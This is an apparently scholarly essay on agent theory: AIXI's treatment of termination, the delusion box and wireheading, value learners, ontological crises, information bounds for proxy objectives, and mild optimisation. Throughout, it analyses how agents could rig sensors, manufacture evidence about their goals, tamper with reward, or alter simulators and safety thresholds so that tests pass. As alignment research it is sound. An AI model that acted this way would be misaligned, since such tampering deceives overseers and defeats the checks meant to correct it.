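Their method required a change to AIXI's original definition for infinite runs, which counted rewards only from histories that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then ends the run, while another gives 0.01 and lets the run continue forever with no more rewards. An agent that follows the original definition chooses the 0.01. The original definition assigns utility 0 to every finite history, however much reward the agent earned. This violates continuity, because the initial segments of a rewarding infinite history all have utility 0,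 no matter how long they are.

### Choosing an interpretation

Wyeth argues against the death reading in the essay *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*. AIXI's hypotheses tend to stop after histories that are easy to describe, and many of those histories have nothing to do with danger. An agent could also be destroyed without its predictions stopping. AIXI is not part of the environments it models, so it might predict death without any loss of probability, by expecting that after its body is destroyed it will see darkness and its actions will have no more effect.

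Wyeth is not convinced that ignorance calls for pessimism either. AIXI's mixture already gives a fair amount of weight to the worst possible continuations, because a short program can behave normally up to some simple history and then produce one. This is one argument for pessimism, but the same is true of the best possible continuations. A commenter on the essay offered a better argument. An agent can't steer towards good results where it can't predict anything, so results there will probably be worse than where it can steer. This supports some pessimism, but not assuming the worst.

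The essay also discusses normalisation, a method that goes back to Ray Solomonoff, whose theory of prediction AIXI builds on. It gives the lost probability to the predictions that remain, in proportion to their size. In the perilous environment, the only prediction that remains after action 2 is a payment of 2, so the risk disappears altogether. Each way of handling the lost probability gives a different value:

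| Treatment of lost probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Count only runs that never end | 1 | 0 |
| Death, with rewards counted up to the end | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, with 1 as the lowest reward | 1 | 4/3 |
| Normalisation | 1 | 2 |

There is some evidence that normalisation helps with prediction. Wyeth reports that a normalised mixture can learn the predictable parts of a partly adversarial sequence, while the original mixture fails. Using normalisation to choose actions is reckless if the run really can end, because it assumes that the run will not end. AIXI drifts towards the same belief even without normalisation when it keeps taking risks and surviving them.

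If a designer knows that a run can end, for instance because someone may switch the agent off, it is safer to include the end among the observations and score it explicitly. Martin and colleagues' equivalent state does this with a score of 0 for everything after death, but any other score would work equally well. The agent's attitude to being switched off then no longer depends on where the designer put the zero of the reward scale. The probability still missing comes only from hypotheses that have stopped predicting, and is more naturally read as ignorance.

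## Scoring the world or scoring the agent's own inputs

Adding the end of a run to the agent's observations lets a designer score it, but observations can be wrong. Suppose a courier's screen lists each delivery as on time or late, and the courier can rig it before setting out so that it always shows "on time". The job takes a few minutes, which lowers the chance of a clear motorway from 0.7 to 0.65:

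| Plan | Chance that the screen shows three on time | Chance that all three are on time |
|---|---|---|
| Take the motorway | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Rig the screen, then take the motorway | 1 | 0.65 |

If U2 scores what the screen shows, the courier rigs it. If U2 scores the parcels, rigging only wastes time.

### Utility that the agent has to infer

A utility function on observations is easy to apply, because the agent has its observations to hand. A function on world histories can depend on facts that the agent never sees, so the agent may only be able to estimate it. After a history h, the expected utility is the average over the world histories w that contain h, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is:

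E[U | h] = Σ P(w | h) · U(w)

(If the run isn't over, the probabilities also depend on the policy the agent will follow.)

If the screen is normally reliable, three good readings on an ordinary day give an expected utility of 1 under U2. If the courier began the day by rigging the screen, the same readings give only 0.65, because they are no longer evidence about the parcels. The expected utility therefore depends on the courier's actions as well as its observations.

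If the courier could also erase its memory of rigging the screen, it would be confident that evening that the day had been perfect. But it chooses the plan in the morning, when it expects a perfect day with probability 0.65. An agent that maximises expected utility judges a plan by the probabilities it assigns when choosing, not by how high its later estimate of utility will be.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the difference with a reward-issuing box inside the agent. An agent that tries to get a high output from the box has a reason to take control of it, even if the box punishes it for trying. If the agent instead uses the current box to score the expected results of each plan, a plan to tamper with the box gets a low score.

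Scoring the world isn't enough, since the screen is part of the world. If a function gives 1 to every world history in which the screen shows three on-time deliveries, the agent still has a reason to rig the screen. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) likewise points out that some utility functions on states of the environment directly assign high utility to self-delusion. The designer has to choose a function that depends on the parcels themselves.

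### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what agents like AIXI would do with a delusion box, a device that lets an agent replace its observations with any others. One of their agents maximises rewards between 0 and 1. Let p be its probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least p, and not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), so the agent uses the box once

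p > 1/(2 − r)

With r = 0.5, the threshold is 2/3. Ring and Orseau assume that exploration can make p as high as necessary.

Another of their agents has a goal instead of rewards, but the goal is a function of its observations. It uses the box too, as long as that produces the right observations sooner than real work would. Replacing rewards with a utility function thus makes no difference if the function still scores only the inputs. An agent that scores its own correct predictions feeds itself a predictable sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids using the box all the time, because the box hides the complicated environment it wants to learn about. (Ring and Orseau offer arguments for these claims, not complete proofs.)

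### Dewey's value learners

In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed agents that are uncertain about their own utility function. The designer supplies a set of candidate functions and a rule, P(U | h), for how likely each one is after any history. A value learner then maximises

EU(π) = Σ P(h | π) Σ P(U | h) · U(h)

Suppose a courier thinks it equally likely that the dispatcher wants U1 or U2, and we divide U1 by 3 so that both run from 0 to 1. The back roads are worth 0.8 under U1 and 0.512 under U2, or 0.656 on average. The motorway is worth 0.7 under both, so without more information the courier takes the motorway. If it can phone the dispatcher first, it will take the back roads for U1 and the motorway for U2, which averages 0.75, so the call is worth making.

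This works only because the courier judges each future by what it will then know about the goal. If it used today's half-and-half mixture throughout, the plan to phone would be worth (0.656 + 0.7)/2 = 0.678, less than the 0.7 from taking the motorway without asking. So it would avoid the call, because the answer might lead it to take the back roads. The essay *value learners and wireheading* makes the same point about a sandwich-delivery drone, which has to use the utility function it will have after it acts.

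Under Dewey's proposal, the designer doesn't need to know the right utility function in advance, but still has to choose the candidate functions, their scales and the evidence rule. The choice of scales can change the agent's decision. If U1 is left undivided, the back roads average 1.456 and the motorway 1.4, so a courier who can't phone switches to the back roads.

According to *value learners and wireheading*, a value learner can't tamper with its goal in the usual way, because the evidence rule is part of its calculation rather than an object in the world. But the evidence is in the world, and a careless rule lets the agent manufacture it. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a chess program that can either reach a neutral position or lose, and is unsure which of two utility functions is correct. The first has probability 2/3 and scores a loss as −1, while the second scores it as 1.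 Both score the neutral position as 0. The program can also fix its reward sensor at 1. A reward of 1 after a loss fits only the second function, so by losing and fixing the sensor, the program becomes certain of that function and expects a utility of 1.

The rule at fault interprets the reading as if nobody had touched the sensor. Everitt and Hutter say a rule that allowed for tampering would probably solve the problem directly, but they fear it would be too hard to write. The designer would have to recognise tampering inside the program's own representation of the world, which may be as opaque as a neural network. Everitt and Hutter instead forbid any action after which the expected rewards differ from those predicted by the program's beliefs about its goal. Under those beliefs, a loss gives a reward of 1 with probability only 1/3, so the program may not fix the sensor at 1. Losing is then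 worth −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, and the program prefers the neutral position. Their proof covers a single action and a single reward, so whether the result holds for longer runs remains an open question.

A value learner might also change the people it is learning from. *Embedded Agency* describes a hypothetical drug that makes people want nothing but more of the drug. If the agent's task is to satisfy whatever people turn out to want, giving them the drug makes the task easier, even if the agent's beliefs about their wishes are perfectly accurate. An agent that used only evidence about what people wanted before it acted wouldn't have this incentive, but it would also ignore any later change of mind that they would endorse.

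### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

Hibbard's proposal in *Model-based Utility Functions* has two steps. The agent first learns a model of its environment, by looking for the program q that best combines simplicity with a good fit to its history. It then computes utility from the model's internal states, z:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z)

This is the earlier average over world histories, except that the agent trusts one best model instead of spreading its belief over many.

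In one of Hibbard's two examples, a switch keeps its position for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 whenever its last action matches the switch. It normally sees the switch, so it is right for three steps out of four and guesses on the other, which averages 0.875. A delusion box would let it set its own reading but would hide the switch:

| What the action must match | Without the box | With the box |
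|---|---|---|
| The switch | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| The reading | 0.875 | 1 |

In Hibbard's other example, the agent has to match a variable that it cannot observe but can infer from two variables that it can. Using the box would block its view of those two variables and make its guesses worse, so the agent again does not use it.

The agent avoids the box only because it needs the information. Its utility function doesn't penalize false readings, so the argument stops applying once the agent has no use for further observations. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent that had learned the model would no longer need to make observations. A U2 courier would likewise be indifferent to rigging the screen if doing so took no time and the readings couldn't help with later choices. Indifference is much less dangerous than wanting to be deceived, but an indifferent agent may not keep its sensors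 working.

Hibbard also considers an agent that can rewrite itself. If it does so only when the change is a strict improvement, it keeps its utility function, because it judges every replacement by its current function. The proof assumes that nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program.

The harder problem is that the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests writing specifications that the agent later matches to parts of the model. For "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", the designer might supply a name, an address and photographs. The agent must find something in its model that fits them, and something else that counts as this person's health. If it finds nothing, it fails or keeps looking. It could also find the wrong thing and pursue the wrong goal without any sign of trouble. In *Wireheading,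 the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard accepts that the agent needs an accurate model, but replies that a bad model causes simpler disasters than self-delusion, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

### Mennen's variant of AIXI

AIXI adds up rewards that it reads from its observations. An earlier modification, which Mennen discusses in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, instead scored the whole sequence of actions and observations. Its designer could list actions that looked like tampering and penalise them, but Mennen objected that the agent would exploit any flaw in the list.

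Mennen's own version gives the utility function a different input. The agent's hypotheses are deterministic programs, so a program q and a sequence of actions together settle everything that happens, including whatever the agent doesn't observe. The agent chooses its policy to maximise

Σ 2^(−length of q) · U(q, a₁a₂…aₘ)

where the sum covers the programs that reproduce its observations so far, and the policy and the program determine the later actions. Mennen assumes that U is bounded, so the sum converges.

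Two programs can now have different utilities even if they print the same observations. Suppose the courier's screen showed three on-time deliveries one day, and two programs fit that observation. In the shorter program the parcels were on time, and in the other, which is two bits longer, the screen was stuck and the parcels were late. The longer program has a quarter of the shorter one's weight, so the day has an expected utility of 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8 under U2. Unlike Hibbard's agent, this one includes the less likely explanation in the average.

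Mennen writes that U only has to determine everything that happens in the program and how desirable it is. This is a demanding requirement, because nothing in a program is labelled "parcel". One program might represent the town as streets and vans, another as atoms, and a third in a way nobody has thought of, and U has to identify the late parcels in all of them.

If the world is too complicated for any of the programs to match exactly, the programs with the most weight will be approximations that have predicted the observations well. They may still be wrong about the parcels, and the agent never applies U to the real ones.

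### Why averages don't define the goal

An agent can act only on its own history, so hidden facts affect its choices only through their expected value given that history. For each complete agent history h, let Ū(h) = E[U | h]. If we group world histories by the agent history each contains, we see that every policy has the same expected utility under Ū as under U. So as long as the agent's beliefs stay fixed, we can replace any utility function on world histories with one on the agent's histories without changing its choices.

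Even to write Ū directly, the designer would have to reason about the world, working out what every possible history is evidence of. The 0.65 for a day with a rigged screen, for example, came from U2 and the odds of a clear motorway. For Mennen's agent, the designer would also have to divide by the total weight of all the programs that fit the history, which no algorithm can compute.

Ū also incorporates the designer's beliefs. A designer who assumes that screens never stick will assign 1 to every day with three good readings, including days when three customers phone to complain. U2 contains no such assumption, so an agent that applies it with better beliefs can take the calls into account.

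### When the model changes

A utility function on the world has to describe the world in particular terms, and the agent's best model may later use different ones. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and has to keep a room at a certain temperature. Its utility function defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic or clearly defined objects. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis because the agent's ontology, its list of what exists, no longer contains the things that define its goal.

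The agent could avoid the crisis by scoring only its inputs, which keep the same form in every model. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes.

The proposal is to translate each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. If φ(s′ | s) is the probability of old state s′ given new state s, the new utility is

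U_new(s) = Σ φ(s′ | s) · U_old(s′)

To find φ, the agent also looks for a translation in the other direction. With a good pair of translations, the agent can translate a new state into the old model, predict there what an action will do, translate the result back, and get nearly the prediction that the new model gives directly. The same must hold starting from the old model, and the two models must also predict similar observations. De Blanc scores each mismatch with a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, then searches for the pair of translations with the smallest total.

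The paper's example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four squares. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The best translation from ten runs of the search was roughly as follows, with the last column added for a different goal, standing on the old third square:

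| New square | Old square | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the agent still goes to the right end, as it should. For the other goal, the third square, it is less clear where the agent should go. In the old corridor, that square was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new one, these are different squares, and the method sends the agent to the one next to the right end. That is the wrong place if the designer chose the third square because it was two steps from the door on the left, a reason the old utility function did not record.

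De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It handles only models with finitely many states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. The search also found several solutions that were only locally best.

Hidden facts raise a more basic objection. Suppose an agent can turn over a coin in a sealed box but never see it, and the goal is to have the coin heads up. If the new model is an exact copy of the old one, translating heads as heads gives a perfect match, but so does translating heads as tails, because turning the coin over works the same way in both cases and the agent sees nothing in either. The method could therefore reverse the goal. The names of the states can't rule out the second translation, because De Blanc requires the translation to use only the states' structure. Designers who score the world instead of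 the inputs do so because of facts like this one, which the inputs don't reveal.

*Embedded Agency* suggests that people avoid many such crises because what they value exists only in high-level models, which is close to Kosoy's reply to Demski about people and particles. This helps when the new theory is about the small parts of familiar things, but *Embedded Agency* leaves open what the agent should do if the familiar things themselves turn out to be badly defined.

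## How much information a safe outcome function needs

Even an agent with a perfect model of the world needs a utility function that scores outcomes correctly. One sentence is enough to specify U2. But an objective for running a power grid has to cover everything a capable agent might do to the grid, and if the designer forgets something, the agent may cause a blackout.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studied one common mistake in writing objectives. In March 2026 the same three researchers proved a more general theorem, which gives the minimum information about people's real preferences that an objective must contain for a very capable agent to pursue it safely.

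### The bound

In the model, an outcome is the whole sequence of observations the agent will receive. The objective therefore scores the agent's inputs, although the mathematics would work equally well for world histories. The true function r* gives each outcome its real value, which is at most 1, and the proxy r̂ gives the value the agent acts on. The designer fixes the proxy without knowing which outcomes will be possible. The agent then knows exactly how its environment works and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy value.

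The researchers compare the result with two baselines. The first is the expected true value of the best policy someone could choose without detailed knowledge of the environment or the true function, which roughly corresponds to how things go now. The second is the expected true value when the capable agent maximises a proxy unrelated to the true function. They consider cases where the second is much lower, because skilled pursuit of an arbitrary objective does more damage than simple or random behaviour. The safety threshold t lies between the two baselines.

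The theorem assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent and follow the same distribution, and that what the agent can bring about reveals nothing about those values. To reach the threshold, the proxy must then satisfy

I(r*; r̂) ≥ D / p

D = t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))

The left side is the mutual information, the average number of bits that the proxy reveals about the true function. D is a divergence that measures how far the threshold t is from the baseline term b, which is the expected true value under an unrelated proxy plus half the standard deviation. The researchers define an outcome's expected attainability as the highest probability with which the agent could bring it about, averaged over the possible environments, and p is the greatest expected attainability of any outcome.

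The division by p makes sense if we think of the proxy as a ranked list of back-up plans. Suppose each outcome is attainable in one environment in a million. Giving a perfect outcome the top score would then achieve almost nothing, because the agent could rarely bring it about. The agent goes down the list until it reaches an outcome it can attain, which takes about a million entries on average, and these entries must be safe often enough to meet the threshold. D is the information needed for each entry, and 1/p is the number of entries.

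### Putting in numbers

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.01, D is about 2.33 bits. If p is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 291 kilobytes, which is less than a typical photograph. Other values give:

| Baseline term b | Greatest attainability p | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 291 kilobytes |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1.1 megabytes |
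| 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 291 megabytes |
| 0.01 | 1 in a trillion | 291 gigabytes |

Making the baseline 10,000 times smaller only roughly quadruples the bound, because b appears inside a logarithm. Making p a thousand times smaller makes the bound a thousand times larger. If all the information has to come from people choosing between two options, even the smallest figure requires at least 2.3 million choices, because each choice supplies at most one bit.

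The three researchers expect far larger numbers. In their example of a coding agent, an outcome includes every future prompt, all the data the agent reads, and the logs from its code in use. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes of data, and that a sufficient list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

This example seems to confuse the length of an outcome with the information needed to pick out a safe one. By the researchers' own analysis, the information needed depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If outcomes are either safe, with a value of 1, or worthless, a baseline term of 0.01 means that about one in 2,700 is safe. Picking out a safe one then takes about 11 bits, however long the logs are. It would take a terabyte only if a random outcome had about a 1 in 2^(8 trillion) chance of being safe. The baseline concerns outcomes that an agent would actually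 bring about, so the fact that most terabyte-long strings are gibberish doesn't make safe outcomes that rare.

A tiny p is much easier to defend. Suppose an outcome records 1,000 coin tosses that the agent can't influence. Then no exact outcome has an attainability above 1 in 2^1000, so with the same D the bound exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. A designer could still specify U2 in one sentence, because U2 ignores the tosses. The theorem doesn't apply to U2, since outcomes that differ only in the tosses have the same value. The amount of information a real objective needs therefore depends mainly on how closely the values of different outcomes are related.

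### The assumptions

If the values of outcomes are independent, learning that one outcome is terrible gives no information about another that differs by a single typing error. For most goals, the values aren't independent. If a designer knows that the true function is one of 1,024 candidates, ten bits are enough to identify it, and no proxy can carry more than ten bits of information about it. A courier who is unsure only whether the dispatcher wants U1 or U2 needs one bit.

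The researchers address this by dividing outcomes into groups called cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same value, and the values of different cells are independent. The same bound holds, but p is now the greatest expected attainability of any cell. They argue that grouping outcomes hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. If the environment is deterministic and either all or none of each cell's outcomes are attainable, a cell is no easier to attain than a single outcome in it.

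The bound can be much lower if attainability varies within a cell. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each attainable with probability one in a million, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is attainable is about 63%. If every cell is like this, the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to fewer than four. Real cells are probably somewhere between these two cases. "Every parcel arrives on time" includes a vast range of possible days, and an obstacle that rules out one of them often leaves others attainable. But the cell model assumes that the agent already knows which outcomes belong to the same cell, and in practice it might have to learn that too.

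The theorem also assumes that the objective is fixed in advance. A designer who could answer questions later wouldn't need a list for every possible environment. If one outcome in 2,700 is safe, an agent that knows its environment could propose attainable outcomes one at a time and expect to find a safe one after about 2,700 questions. This works only if the agent describes the outcomes honestly and the designer can judge them.

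Finally, the agent knows its environment completely and maximises the proxy without restraint. Developers often train current systems with rewards for a limited time and then deploy them with fixed parameters, so these systems don't explicitly maximise anything during use. The researchers leave open whether some might behave as if they did.

### Small errors

The bound is a minimum, and a proxy can contain far more information than it requires and still be dangerous. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting makes two trains collide. A proxy that matches the first three values but assigns 1 to the collision is wrong about only one setting, but a strong enough agent will choose it.

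Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state perfect and don't value all states equally, any error rate that permits even one wrong score also permits a proxy that leads to the worst state. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, so a proxy can score 99.9% of them correctly and still lead to the worst one. In a continuous world, a proxy with a narrow enough spike at the worst point will pass any test of average accuracy. These theorems show only that disastrous proxies exist, and Cross and colleagues note that training may be unlikely to produce them. The information bound goes further in one respect, because it concerns the average result and not just the worst proxy that could pass a test.

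An objective can also include everything people care about but weigh it wrongly. In 2020, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled proxies that leave out some things people value. According to Cross and colleagues, Neth objected that this model omits proxies that include everything in simplified form. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) also examines when maximising a proxy is harmful, and suggests that the answer causes problems for applying decision theory.

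Their example of such a proxy is a restaurant. Suppose people value 2a + b, where a is customer satisfaction and b is the number of meals, but the agent maximises a + 2b. If the agent can choose any mix with a + b = 1, it provides no satisfaction and achieves a true value of 1, when 2 was possible. If the constraint is a² + b² = 1, it provides some of both and achieves 1.79, when 2.24 was possible. The loss from the error therefore depends on which trade-offs are available.

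### Mistaking means for ends

The way people supply the information makes some errors likely. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that can't tell the difference may treat eating vegetables as her goal when it is only a means to health.

Marklund and colleagues show how badly this can go in an example with three states. An agent starts in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each step it tries to move on, it has a small probability ε of reaching an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or go on to the goal, which gives a reward of M and returns it to the start. If M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on averages about 0.19 per step. If the proxy gives the intermediate state a reward of 1 because it leads to the goal, staying there averages 1 per step under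 the proxy, while moving on averages only 0.21. An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore stays there forever, and its true average reward is −1, the worst possible.

Marklund and colleagues define the mistake as blending the reward with the value function:

(1 − β) × reward + β × value

With these numbers, a β just over 0.06 is enough to trap the agent. They prove that for any fixed β above 0, however small, the same happens when M is large enough and ε is small enough. The trap requires a valuable goal that the agent can rarely reach and a stepping stone where it can stay.

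A common way of learning rewards can produce this blend. People compare two short clips of behaviour, and the algorithm treats their choice as a comparison of the total reward within each clip. If people also consider where each clip is heading, the algorithm counts expected future rewards as present ones. Marklund and colleagues prove that when each clip is a single step and enough comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. They describe a 2018 experiment in which an agent trained with learned rewards on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung.

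*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes a remedy, which is to score each clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state. The algorithm then learns rewards and values separately and can recover people's goals even if their beliefs about the future are wrong. This depends on people choosing the way the model assumes.

### Asking while acting

A designer can specify less in advance if the agent can ask questions during use. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. A genie that knew it might have misunderstood could have asked whether he meant food as well. But people can't review everything a capable agent does. Van Roy suggests that an AI system could compare two courses of action and give a short reason for its choice, so that a person only has to agree or disagree.

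Which questions the agent asks also matters. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) considers feedback that is misleading on a small share of cases. Two possible reward functions differ only on those cases, so a limited number of ordinary questions may not show which is right. The problem disappears if the agent can recognise these cases and get reliable answers about them. If they make up one case in 1,000, the agent has to look through about 1,000 cases to find one, but needs a reliable answer only for that one.

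### Optimising less

The three researchers also prove that a limited agent can make use of a poor proxy. Start with policies that look equally good in advance, and choose among them with probabilities proportional to

e^(λ × expected proxy value)

With λ = 0, the agent picks a policy at random. As λ grows, it increasingly picks policies that score well on the proxy. According to the theorem, for any limit above zero on the proxy's information, some proxy within that limit, used with some λ above 0, does better on average than an uninformed policy. The main condition is that policies that look equally good in advance are sometimes not equally good.

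Suppose there are 1,000 such policies. Of these, 499 have a true value of 1, 500 have 0.5, and one is a disaster with a true value of 0. The proxy gives them 1, 0 and 5 respectively. The expected true value is then:

| λ | Expected true value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.749 |
| 0.8 | 0.817 |
| 1 | 0.801 |
| 2 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 0.003 |

Mild optimisation helps because the proxy is accurate for nearly every policy, but strong optimisation selects the policy for which it is least accurate. The expected proxy value rises from each row of the table to the next, so the designer can't use it to tell when to stop optimising.

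*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall in experiments in 2023. Developers already limit optimisation by keeping a language model close to its original version during training, or by stopping training early. Cross and colleagues favour quantilizers, which choose at random from the top fraction of actions. In the example, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of policies chooses among the disaster and 99 good ones, so it averages 0.99, but one that picks from the top 0.1% always chooses the disaster.

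### Judging actions instead of outcomes

Another option is to score the agent's actions instead of their results. Suppose an agent that writes software for a power grid scores well when there are few outages. It might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and alter the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. A designer can't list every such trick in advance, but a reviewer who scores each proposed action and knows what the thresholds are for will reject the change.

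Histories include actions, so a utility function over histories can judge actions too, as U_π does. The important difference is whether the agent plans for later scores. With γ = 0, it considers only the review of its next action, so it has no reason to use its knowledge of the environment to steer towards something the reviewer will overrate. With γ close to 1, it may treat later reviews as another outcome to pursue and choose actions that make the reviewer easier to please.

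The reviewer then has to predict the consequences of each plan. A reviewer who can't foresee that a change will cause a blackout next year will approve it, and will also reject good plans that look strange.

Each action can be scored by exactly how much worse it is than the best action available. In the three-state example, staying in the intermediate state scores about −1.19 a step and moving on scores 0, so the agent moves on. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Knox and colleagues noted that exact scores of this kind leave the best policy unchanged, but found that agents did poorly with learned approximations. An error that gives even a slightly positive score to something the agent can repeat forever may trap it again.
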